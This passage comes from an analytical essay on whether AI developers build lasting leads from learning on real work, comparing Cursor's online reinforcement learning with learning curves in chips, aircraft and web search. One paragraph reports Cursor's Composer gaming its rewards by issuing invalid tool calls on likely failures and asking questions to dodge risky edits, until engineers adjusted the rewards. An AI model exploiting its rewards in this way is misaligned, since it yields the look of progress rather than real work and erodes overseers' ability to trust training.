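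The theory treats a model's strategies as a fixed list, which is too simple. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. But the theory does explain why two models can respond differently to the same training, and how that training can help with one job and hurt another, so a company that trained its AI on litigation would have to test it again on tax.

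### Reed's argument that most work has to be practised

All these experiments test skills that people have written about at length and that software or another model can grade. Most jobs are different, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies won't master them from inside a data centre. He is replying to the forecast that once AI can do AI research, a laboratory will soon have superhuman AI in every field.

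Reed thinks that AIs, like people, become good at what they practise, and that for most work AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about closing a funding round or negotiating with a militia, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself.

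Reed argues that learning from far fewer examples, as people often say future models will, doesn't help when there are none. He thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right things. Even in programming, he notes, maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that pass one popular test's automatic graders. He adds that in a market the information may not exist yet, because what customers want becomes known only when somebody offers them something and they buy it or don't.

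Reed doubts that AI researchers could perfect a continual learning method in the laboratory and then release an AI that could immediately pick up any job. He thinks they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best.

The most serious objection is that developers may not need to train models for each job separately. According to Reed, when Patel pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei on this point in an interview, Amodei repeatedly compared reinforcement learning with the early days of training on text. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model, GPT-2, on a wide range of text instead of training it for each task, and it gained many abilities. Reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks might have the same effect, and a long context window could supply the knowledge specific to a job. The model would be like a new lawyer who arrives with a general education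 and reads the firm's files. A window of two million tokens holds about 4,000 pages.

The transfer results partly support this reply. The model that practised puzzles improved in mathematics without further training in it. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as their own models saw. It scored 50.0% in graduate-level science, compared with 43.4% for the model that practised only mathematics. But on open-ended requests it won 30.3% of the time, almost the same as the mathematics model. Training on more subjects and far more questions made almost no difference to a skill that the checker didn't reward, which is what Reed would predict.

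Long context helps when there is something useful to put in it. The medical exam was an ideal case because thousands of solved questions already existed. Reed objects that in most occupations nobody has kept such records, so a model with a huge context window would have no more material to use than a model with a small one. Somebody has to do the work first and record what happened, though once may be enough if other models can then read the notes.

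Reed is convincing about where skill will have to come from, but less helpful about how many firms there will be. He suggests the winning move for Anthropic or OpenAI may be to "conquer verticals one by one", taking over whole industries and running them. A company that did this would become a generalist, and Patel would ask why it shouldn't enter many industries at the same time. Reed also thinks organisations with records of real work have much more power than they realise. If so, these customers might keep the profits.

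### How Cursor learns from programmers

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, provides good evidence of what models gain from practice on real work. Its maker, the startup Anysphere, trained its own models on the reactions of programmers who used them. That makes Cursor at least as close to a continual learner as Trajectory's service, though only for programming.

The simpler of its two learning systems is Tab, which guesses a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they turn those keystrokes into training. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

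$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction given by a standard formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes that action in that state, and $R$ is the reward. Each adjustment makes rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely. The calculation is correct only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new reactions, which takes an hour and a half to two hours.

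Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. A rival with a hundredth of Cursor's users would need more than a week to receive as many, and this advantage is the start of a data feedback loop. By Cursor's measurements, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out bad suggestions, which is useful but isn't the same as writing better code.

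Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks. The company extended the method to it in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they kept the model's edits.
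3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests and releases it if it has not become worse.

In a trial that gave different users different versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These figures also come from Cursor, which was selling the product, but they are modest enough to be believable. They don't show whether the gains keep adding up over hundreds of cycles or soon level off, which heavily affects how protected a leader is in Hagiu and Wright's model.

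Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to one of its tools, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written, it learned to ask users questions instead of attempting risky edits. Engineers noticed and changed the rewards each time. A company that wanted to train an AI in 923 occupations this way would need a sensible reward for each one and people who could tell when the AI was exploiting it. More computers won't remove this barrier to entering a field.

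Programming is also an unusually easy field for such a system. Jackson and colleagues point out that they can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, and that users usually react within an hour. They couldn't simulate the users well, as Reed would expect, and users are what a company without customers would lack.

Every Cursor user gets the improved model, so this is across-user learning. The company was also looking into versions tailored to particular organisations, which would add within-user learning and make those customers harder for competitors to attract.

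### How Composer compared with the generalists

According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor argues that a model's weights can hold only limited information, so a model that uses all of them for software engineering in Cursor can be better at that job and cheaper to run than a generalist.

There is better evidence that specialist models are cheaper than that they perform better. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, with general models available at the time. On Cursor's own test, Composer scored 63.2%, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. On a separate index of coding agents from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a typical task cost $0.44 with Composer and $4.14, about nine times as much, with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

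Some of Composer's performance came from the software around it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* compares models inside Cursor's command-line program, where Composer beats both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, where it scored 65 at its highest setting. Cursor had trained Composer in its own software, and models seem to work best in the software they were trained in. The specialist's lead disappeared when whole products were compared, which is the comparison a customer who wanted the best result would make.

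The value of users' data is harder to separate from that of extra training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement over the previous version to more training, harder practice tasks and new learning methods. The company used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one kind, an AI removes a feature from a real program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. Any laboratory with enough computers and public code could make such tasks. The trial with different users comes closest to isolating the effect of private data, and it showed a gain of a few per cent.

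In coding, specialising produced a cheaper product but no clear lead in quality. Cursor soon moved towards general work. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes it as the company's first model built for more than software engineering, and lists finance and legal work among its uses. Its training data included trillions of tokens from programmers' sessions in Cursor, so data from a specialist product helped train a more general model.

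### What Cursor needed from other companies

Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, a general model that the Chinese developer Moonshot had released for anyone to download. Moonshot can't take back that release, but it could keep its next model private. Cursor also offered its users models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell their own coding tools.

Cursor most needed computing power. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing power. SpaceX then agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor said it would now have access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world. Its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in a year, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, but it still preferred to join a company with more computers.

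Cursor's sale to SpaceX put its supply of models at risk. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, and cited Musk's admission in court that his AI company xAI had broken them. xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel if Cursor changed owners.

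Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had reason to play down the loss, but if the figure is right, Cursor could have survived it. Losing several suppliers at once would have been more serious. Anthropic announced that it would provide more computing for Claude in Cursor, so OpenAI's withdrawal looked like a chance for Anthropic to sell more.

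The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline on the day it arrived, and on 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's most capable model, Astra, and adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), neither side disclosed the financial terms.

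OpenAI's change of mind fits Nadella's argument that a model company can't risk driving away the businesses that build on it. But OpenAI did try, and Anthropic had acted similarly in June 2025, when it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. In both cases the supplier acted when a rival laboratory bought the specialist or seemed about to. A specialist that stays independent may be safer from such restrictions, as long as it can pay for its own training, but Cursor decided it needed SpaceX's computers even with billions in revenue.

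## Learning curves and data advantages in older industries

Chip makers, aircraft builders and search companies have learned from experience for decades, and economists have measured how much it helped them. They have also estimated how quickly the gains from experience shrink and how much one firm's experience helps its rivals. Both affect how long a company would stay ahead if its AI had done the most work.

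### The learning curve

Economists usually describe learning in a factory with a power law:

$$c(E)=c_1E^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the number of units the firm has made, $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $c(E)$ is the cost after $E$ units, and the exponent $b$ determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of experience multiplies cost by $2^{-b}$, so cost always falls by the same percentage, $1-2^{-b}$, which is called the learning rate. The formula applies equally well to errors, and Patel's guess about diminishing returns to deployment had this form.

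| Exponent $b$ | Fewer errors after each doubling | Errors of a rival with a tenth of the leader's experience | Errors of a rival with a hundredth | Experience needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1.26 times the leader's | 1.58 times | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.58 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |

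Whether a lead matters depends largely on the exponent. At 0.3, an insurer that chose the smaller company would get twice as many mistakes in its claims. At 0.1, it would get 26% more, which a lower price or a slightly better underlying model might offset.

The table assumes that the rival always has a tenth of the leader's experience, which means it has a tenth as many customers every year. The advantage from a head start alone shrinks much faster. Suppose two companies deploy the same number of AI workers, one starts a year earlier, and $b$ is 0.3. After one year of operation, the later company makes 23% more errors than the earlier one. After ten years, it makes 3% more. Starting first therefore gives a company a lasting advantage only if the early lead also wins it more customers.

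### Memory chips

When a factory starts making a new memory chip, as much as 90% of its output can be faulty. With practice, that share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this learning effect using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. Their data cover seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, from chips holding about 4,000 bits to chips holding about 16 million.

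The firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price and each firm's share of sales. In the standard model they used, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and a firm with a larger share must have lower costs. As in Hagiu and Wright's model, firms may sell below cost early on to gain experience.

Chip costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. The estimates for individual chip generations are less reliable. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for the one-megabit chip dropped from 18% to 1%.

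They also estimated how much firms learned from each other. In a slightly simplified form, a firm's effective experience is

$$E_i=Q_i+s\,(Q_{\text{world}}-Q_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is everything the firm has made, $Q_{\text{world}}$ is everything all firms have made, and $s$ is the share of a rival's experience that leaks. If $s$ were 0, firms would learn only from their own production. If it were 1, they would all have the same experience. Irwin and Klenow's estimates averaged about 0.3, so making a chip taught a firm roughly three times as much as a rival's making one. Foreign rivals' chips taught it about as much as domestic rivals' did.

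A leak of 0.3 narrows a lead considerably. Suppose the leader has made 100 million chips and its only rival 10 million. With no leak and an exponent of 0.3, the rival's costs are double the leader's. With the leak, the leader has the equivalent of 103 million chips of experience and the rival 40 million, so the rival's costs are only 33% higher. Even a firm that had never made a chip would start at about 1.4 times the leader's costs, if it could use the leaked experience.

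Irwin and Klenow could not tell how knowledge spread between firms. Firms may have sold it through joint ventures, lost it when engineers changed jobs, or traded it in conversations. Knowledge can spread between AI companies in some of the same ways, and they can also distil a rival's model. But a chip engineer who moves to a competitor can explain what went wrong on the production line, while an AI developer's staff may not know what their model has learned about radiology. The spillover between AI companies could be larger or smaller than 0.3.

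### Whether experience survives a new generation

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM chip gave firms an advantage of any practical size with the next in only two of the seven cases they tested, from the 4K chip to the 16K and from the 256K to the one-megabit. Experience with the 16K chip gave firms no clear advantage at 64K. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market with the 64K generation, and five experienced firms left.

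By contrast, *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, carried over widely from one generation to the next and seemed to give experienced firms an advantage. Both studies found that firms learned mostly from their own production and that some of this learning spread to other firms. But their findings on carry-over differ even though the two products are similar and come from the same industry, so neither result is a safe guide to AI.

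AI developers also have product generations, because they replace their underlying models every few months or years. Notes and records of past work can move to the new model, but the developer would have to distil or retrain to carry over what the old model learned in its weights. If the developer lost much of this experience at each replacement, rivals would get a new chance every time, as the newcomers did with the 64K chip. A developer that kept good records of its instances' work would lose less.

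*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields, the share of chips that work, rather than to the volume of production. It also finds that some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only at the site where they developed it, and was lost when the company moved the process. IBM's engineers, whom Irwin and Klenow quote, gave a more positive account. They said that the company's plants quickly shared every improvement in yield, and that staff in Germany and Vermont regularly compared their results in detail. People did this pooling themselves, and it took hard work at both plants even though they were making the same chip.

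### Forgetting in aircraft production

In a simple learning curve, a firm never loses experience. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) tested this on Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed for each plane fell at first, as the curve predicts, but rose again when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year. Experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

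Losses of that size limit how much experience a leader can accumulate. A firm that builds planes at a steady rate and keeps 61% of its experience each year never has more than about 2.6 years' worth, however long it has been in business. A newcomer building at the same rate would reach 92% of that limit after five years. The leader would stay well ahead only by building more planes than the newcomer.

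Much of an aircraft builder's skill is in its workers, who leave or get laid off when orders fall. An AI company can save its trained model, so its experience should last longer than Lockheed's. It could shut down its radiology business for two years and restart with the same skill, unless further training had overwritten it. The AI's knowledge can still go out of date, for example when tax law changes or a hospital replaces the scanners on which the AI learned.

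### What search engines gain from more searches

Search engines learn from use much as Cursor does. They use people's clicks to order the results better for the next person. The usual measure of quality is the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result.

Google has about 90% of the world's searches, and economists disagree about how much of that share it owes to data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used internal records from Microsoft's Bing to estimate the value of data. The study tracked 43,991 queries, none of which had appeared in the previous year, for another year as searches for each accumulated. It counted only changes in click-through rates that came from Bing putting a different result at the top, because the rates can also change when different people are searching. For example, the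 first people to look up a news event want to read about it, while later ones may only be checking a date.

More data kept raising the click-through rate, but by less and less. Each doubling of the number of searches added about half a percentage point. Allcott's team estimates that adding Google's data to Bing's own would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

In an experiment with 2,354 people in the United States, the researchers also tested whether users would care about such an improvement. Some Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and the researchers' software reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size, though the true figure could be as high as 9 points.

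Habit and unfamiliarity mattered more. When the team asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. Among those who had accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it, and most of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. In a simulation, giving people accurate beliefs and removing all obstacles to switching raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Giving Bing all of Google's search data did not change the shares.

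Allcott and colleagues call the data analysis the more speculative part of their study, which uses only new queries and extrapolates from them to popular ones. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation. These ties could bias the study in either direction, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to want a finding that data sharing would barely help Bing.

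AI customers may respond more strongly to quality than people searching the web. A wrongly paid insurance claim costs money, whereas a poor search result wastes a few seconds of the user's time, and a company choosing an AI to handle thousands of claims can test the candidates first. But the finding about unfamiliarity may still apply, and many businesses could stay with the supplier they know without learning how good the others have become.

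### Common and rare queries

The gain from more data differs between common and rare queries, which an average does not show. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same queries repeatedly with the same algorithm, while the researchers varied how much data on past searches it could use. People rated the quality of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

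Extra data improved results substantially for rare queries but made almost no difference for popular ones, on which Cliqz did about as well as Google. Google's results were only slightly worse on rare queries than on popular ones, whereas Cliqz's were much worse. Rare queries made up 74% of traffic, so a small engine could match Google on the most common queries and still disappoint its users most of the time.

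Scale can keep helping with rare cases. Suppose one company's AI has done 100,000 jobs of a certain kind and a rival's has done 10,000.

| How often a problem comes up | Chance that the leader has seen it | Chance that the rival has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 jobs | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 10,000 jobs | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Once in a million jobs | 10% | 1% |

The leader has no advantage on common problems and a large one on fairly rare problems. Neither company has much experience with the rarest. If the leader grew ten times larger, it would gain experience with problems that come up once in a million jobs, and its advantage would shift to those. The value of this advantage depends on how many of a customer's jobs are unusual and what a mistake in one of them costs.

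Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about driver-assistance systems. A moderate amount of driving may be enough to reach 90% accuracy, but 99% takes far more, and 99.99% even more. The last few steps are worth the most, because nobody would trust their life to a system that is right only 90% of the time. With a learning-curve exponent of 0.3, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% takes more than 2,000 times as much experience. A leader could be the only company good enough to sell to hospitals, even if its average error rate was not far below its rivals'. In work where mistakes are easy to fix, such as drafting marketing emails, the same lead would be worth little.

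The search studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Klein's team measured the quality of results and inferred that competition would increase only if large engines shared data, though they doubted that sharing would be enough. Allcott's team also asked whether better results would win users, and found that they mostly would not. Cliqz was also far smaller than Bing, so it had more to gain from each additional batch of data. One of Klein's co-authors, Jens Prüfer, had already argued for data sharing based on the model of tipping markets he built with Schottmüller.

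Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023) studied search records from Yahoo. According to Allcott and colleagues, they found that increasing the number of searches for a query from one to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by three to five percentage points, a little less than the Bing estimate for the same range. Klein and colleagues report that the Yahoo study also found that the engine learned faster from searches when it had information about the person searching. If the same is true of AI workers, a developer would learn more from a thousand jobs if it followed each customer closely than if the jobs were anonymous.

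A small search engine can also benefit from the leader's data without seeing it, by using the leader's outputs. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen with a small Chinese search engine that used the market leader's suggestions for completing a query. When the researchers cut off this access for some users, clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%. AI companies that distil a rival's model benefit in the same way.

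### More history and more products

Amazon predicts weekly sales for a huge number of products to decide how much to stock. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) asked whether two easily confused kinds of additional data improved these predictions: a longer sales history for a product, and more products in the same category.

Amazon's forecasts became more accurate with a longer sales history for a product, with diminishing returns. Adding more products mostly made no difference, so Amazon would not have predicted sales of one toaster much better by selling another hundred kinds. Its forecasts also improved over time for reasons unrelated to either kind of data, and Bajari's team attributes this improvement to better models and technology. A rival with good engineers could achieve those gains without Amazon's sales records.

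For a company whose AI worked in every occupation, each occupation would be like another product in Amazon's data. If the comparison holds, an AI that had covered 900 occupations would be no better at radiology than one that had covered only radiology. But Amazon's forecasting models were statistical tools for a narrow task, and large language models can transfer more of what they learn from one task to another, as the experiments with mathematics and puzzles showed.

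In web search, breadth is also useful because people want one engine for all their queries, even if knowing which page answers a query about a rare disease doesn't help the engine answer one about vintage tractors. An AI worker that handled unusual contracts as well as ordinary ones would attract law firms in the same way, even if it had to learn each kind separately. It is less clear that a hospital would pay more for an AI radiologist that could also prepare its taxes, because it can easily buy the two services from different suppliers.

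### The United States case against Google

The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Much of the case was about what Google paid to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, an amount Allcott and colleagues put at $26 billion a year.

Mehta also found that people entered nine times as many queries on Google each day as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Thirteen months of Google's user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. He concluded that search engines need queries to improve, especially for rare searches, and that Google's default contracts kept rivals from getting enough of them. He had accepted the main elements of a data feedback loop, but Google was also paying to keep queries from its rivals.

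The ruling also contains evidence on the other side. Google's own experiments indicated that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This fits the weak response to Bing's reversed results and suggests that users were not staying with Google mainly for the extra quality its data provided. A company in that position may be safe from competition even after its data have stopped improving the product.

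The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, end its default deals and share data with rivals for ten years, according to Tech Brew (2025). In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He let Google keep paying for default placement but banned exclusive deals, including for its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its web index and some data on how users interact with search results, but not its advertising data.

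Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. The case is therefore better evidence of what a judge concluded about scale than of what happens when a leader has to share its data. If Allcott and colleagues are right, the data alone will do little for Bing. An engine as small as Cliqz would have more to gain, but it would still have to persuade people to try it.

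A similar order might not go far enough for a continually learning AI. Click records are useful to another search engine because it can apply its own algorithm to them. A record of what an AI radiologist was shown and what it answered would help a rival less if it left out the doctors' corrections. The rival would also still have to pay for the training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft and chip makers could not copy a trained worker. When Lockheed wanted to build planes faster, it had to hire people who did not yet know how to build them, and a chip maker that opened a second factory had to teach its staff. An AI company can copy its trained AI, so unlike a chip maker, it could serve the whole market before a rival caught up. But rivals' copies would also learn in parallel, so the leader might have only a few months to use its advantage.

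Chip makers also found it hard to keep their knowledge from competitors, who could hire the engineers who had some of it. AI workers don't resign, so if most of the leak of 0.3 came from people changing jobs, less knowledge might escape from an AI company, and the leader would be safer than the chip makers were.

Most of these firms sold one kind of product, so the studies offer little evidence about whether a company that sells labour in every field could use its lead in one field to take over another. The closest evidence comes from chipmakers moving from one generation of chips to the next. Their experience with the old generation often helped little with the new one, even though the products were nearly the same.

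Web search is the partial exception, since one engine handles questions about law, medicine and tractors, and one company has nearly the whole market. But search is free to users, so a smaller engine can't attract them by charging less. Businesses pay for AI workers, so a company whose AI was slightly worse at a job could still compete by charging half as much.

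## What competition among AI developers has looked like

Since early 2024, no AI developer has stayed far ahead of the others for long. But the models they sold learned little or nothing from customers' work, so this record is better evidence of how fast rivals can copy a method than of how fast they could copy what a model learns from its customers.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models took the lead through June 2026. These 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of their leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

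These figures overstate how often companies displaced each other, because Epoch counts a change of lead between models even when the same company made both. OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. In Epoch's published scores, OpenAI was also first on all but 23 days between 10 June 2025 and the end of June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on those 23 days. Five of the changes of lead in that period were from one OpenAI model to another.

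The margins were often tiny, though. At the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and each estimate could be wrong by several points. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and by the scores it published in May, Google would have led for two more weeks in February and March.

How far open models lag behind the best models is a better measure of imitation, because customers can always turn to a model that anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated this lag for January to May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date when no model was clearly better than it. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025.

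Epoch's test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with resampled test results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the average gap to six months. The gap can be longer for a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no open model passed it on Epoch's scores until April 2026.

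Edwards and Emberson suspect that the true gap is larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But an open model can take business from a leader without being the best. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that Anthropic's customers were paying for.

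### How rivals catch up

The easiest way to imitate a competitor is to read its research. Developers of open models often publish reports on how they trained them. The reports on Motif 3 and KAT-Coder both describe how to combine specialist models into one by distillation, so any laboratory can try the same method. The leading developers of closed models disclose less. Epoch has estimated the compute used to train several of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models, but not the compute used for most of the recent closed models.

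Employees who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Sutskever did much of his work at OpenAI before he founded a competitor. As with the chip makers, outsiders can't easily tell how much these moves matter.

Distillation requires only access to the leader's model, not a paper or a former employee. A rival can start on the day the leader releases the model, but not before. xAI has used this method with OpenAI's models, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found distilled models in commercial use. It is not known how much of the four-month lag is due to each of these channels.

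All three would probably spread a method for continual learning, but they would be less useful for copying what a particular AI had learned at work. To distil an AI radiologist, for example, a rival would need scans to show it, including the unusual ones that make experience valuable. A company without hospital customers might not have them.

### Shares of revenue and use

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 or $10 billion a year later, according to its chief executive in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in February 2026. By August 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. These figures are unaudited.

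It is tempting to turn the last of them into a market share. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, as he explained in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview. Dividing 65 by 110 gives Anthropic 59% of the market, but this compares a fast-growing company's latest rate of sales with a whole year of everybody's spending. If annualized revenue is now $R$ and sales have been growing steadily by a factor of $g$ a year, the company's sales over the past twelve months were

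$$R\int_0^1 g^{-t}\,dt=R\,\frac{1-1/g}{\ln g}$$

With tenfold growth, this is 39% of the $65 billion, or about $25 billion, which is 23% of Azhar's total. The true share was probably lower, because the $65 billion figure dates from August and Anthropic was growing faster than tenfold in 2026.

Market shares have also changed quickly in coding, the largest early use of AI at work. Dylan Patel estimated revenue for the main coding products in November 2025, when he and Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella. By his estimates, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had nearly the whole market at the end of 2024, with annualized revenue of about $500 million. A year later, Copilot's revenue had doubled to about $1 billion, but its share of a $5 to $6 billion market had fallen below 25%. Claude Code and Cursor also had about $1 billion each, and OpenAI's Codex had $700 to $800 million.

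These are shares of products, and shares of the underlying models could be quite different. Cursor, for example, paid part of its revenue to model suppliers that also competed with it. One model company might supply most of the market even when several brands appeared to share it.

Data on which models businesses use come mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Demirer and colleagues tracked its growth during 2025.

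| On OpenRouter | Start of 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on offer | 253 | 651 |
| Companies creating models | 43 | 85 |
| Companies running models for customers | 27 | 90 |

Most of the new creators specialized in open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point in the year. OpenAI is not on that list, although it led Epoch's index for most of the second half of 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had 20% of use four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

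OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that its customers were spending a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Demirer's team cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on this kind of access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, which would give OpenRouter 1% or 2% of the total. Its customers do a lot of coding and chatting with fictional characters, and they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Many of OpenAI's customers use ChatGPT or buy access directly from the company, which may explain why OpenAI does so much better elsewhere than on OpenRouter.

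A developer can also lose market share without losing customers. If the leader serves 60 of 100 customers and 100 new customers all choose a rival, the leader's share drops from 60% to 30%. Something like this seems to have happened often. Most users of a new model do not come from rival developers' models, according to *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's report on a workshop where Fradkin presented the research. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any obvious drop in the use of similar models.

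### Whether customers use several models

Multi-homing means that a customer uses several competing suppliers at once. If many customers do this, several developers can stay in business, and each may get some experience with the same customer's work.

Using models from several developers looks very common inside applications. Fradkin examined two coding tools and two chat services on OpenRouter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both coding tools, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models also had substantial use. One chat service relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude, and the other on two cheap, fast models from Google and Meta. Some applications can also choose the model automatically. GitHub Copilot has a setting that picks one for each request, so a programmer may use models from several suppliers without noticing.

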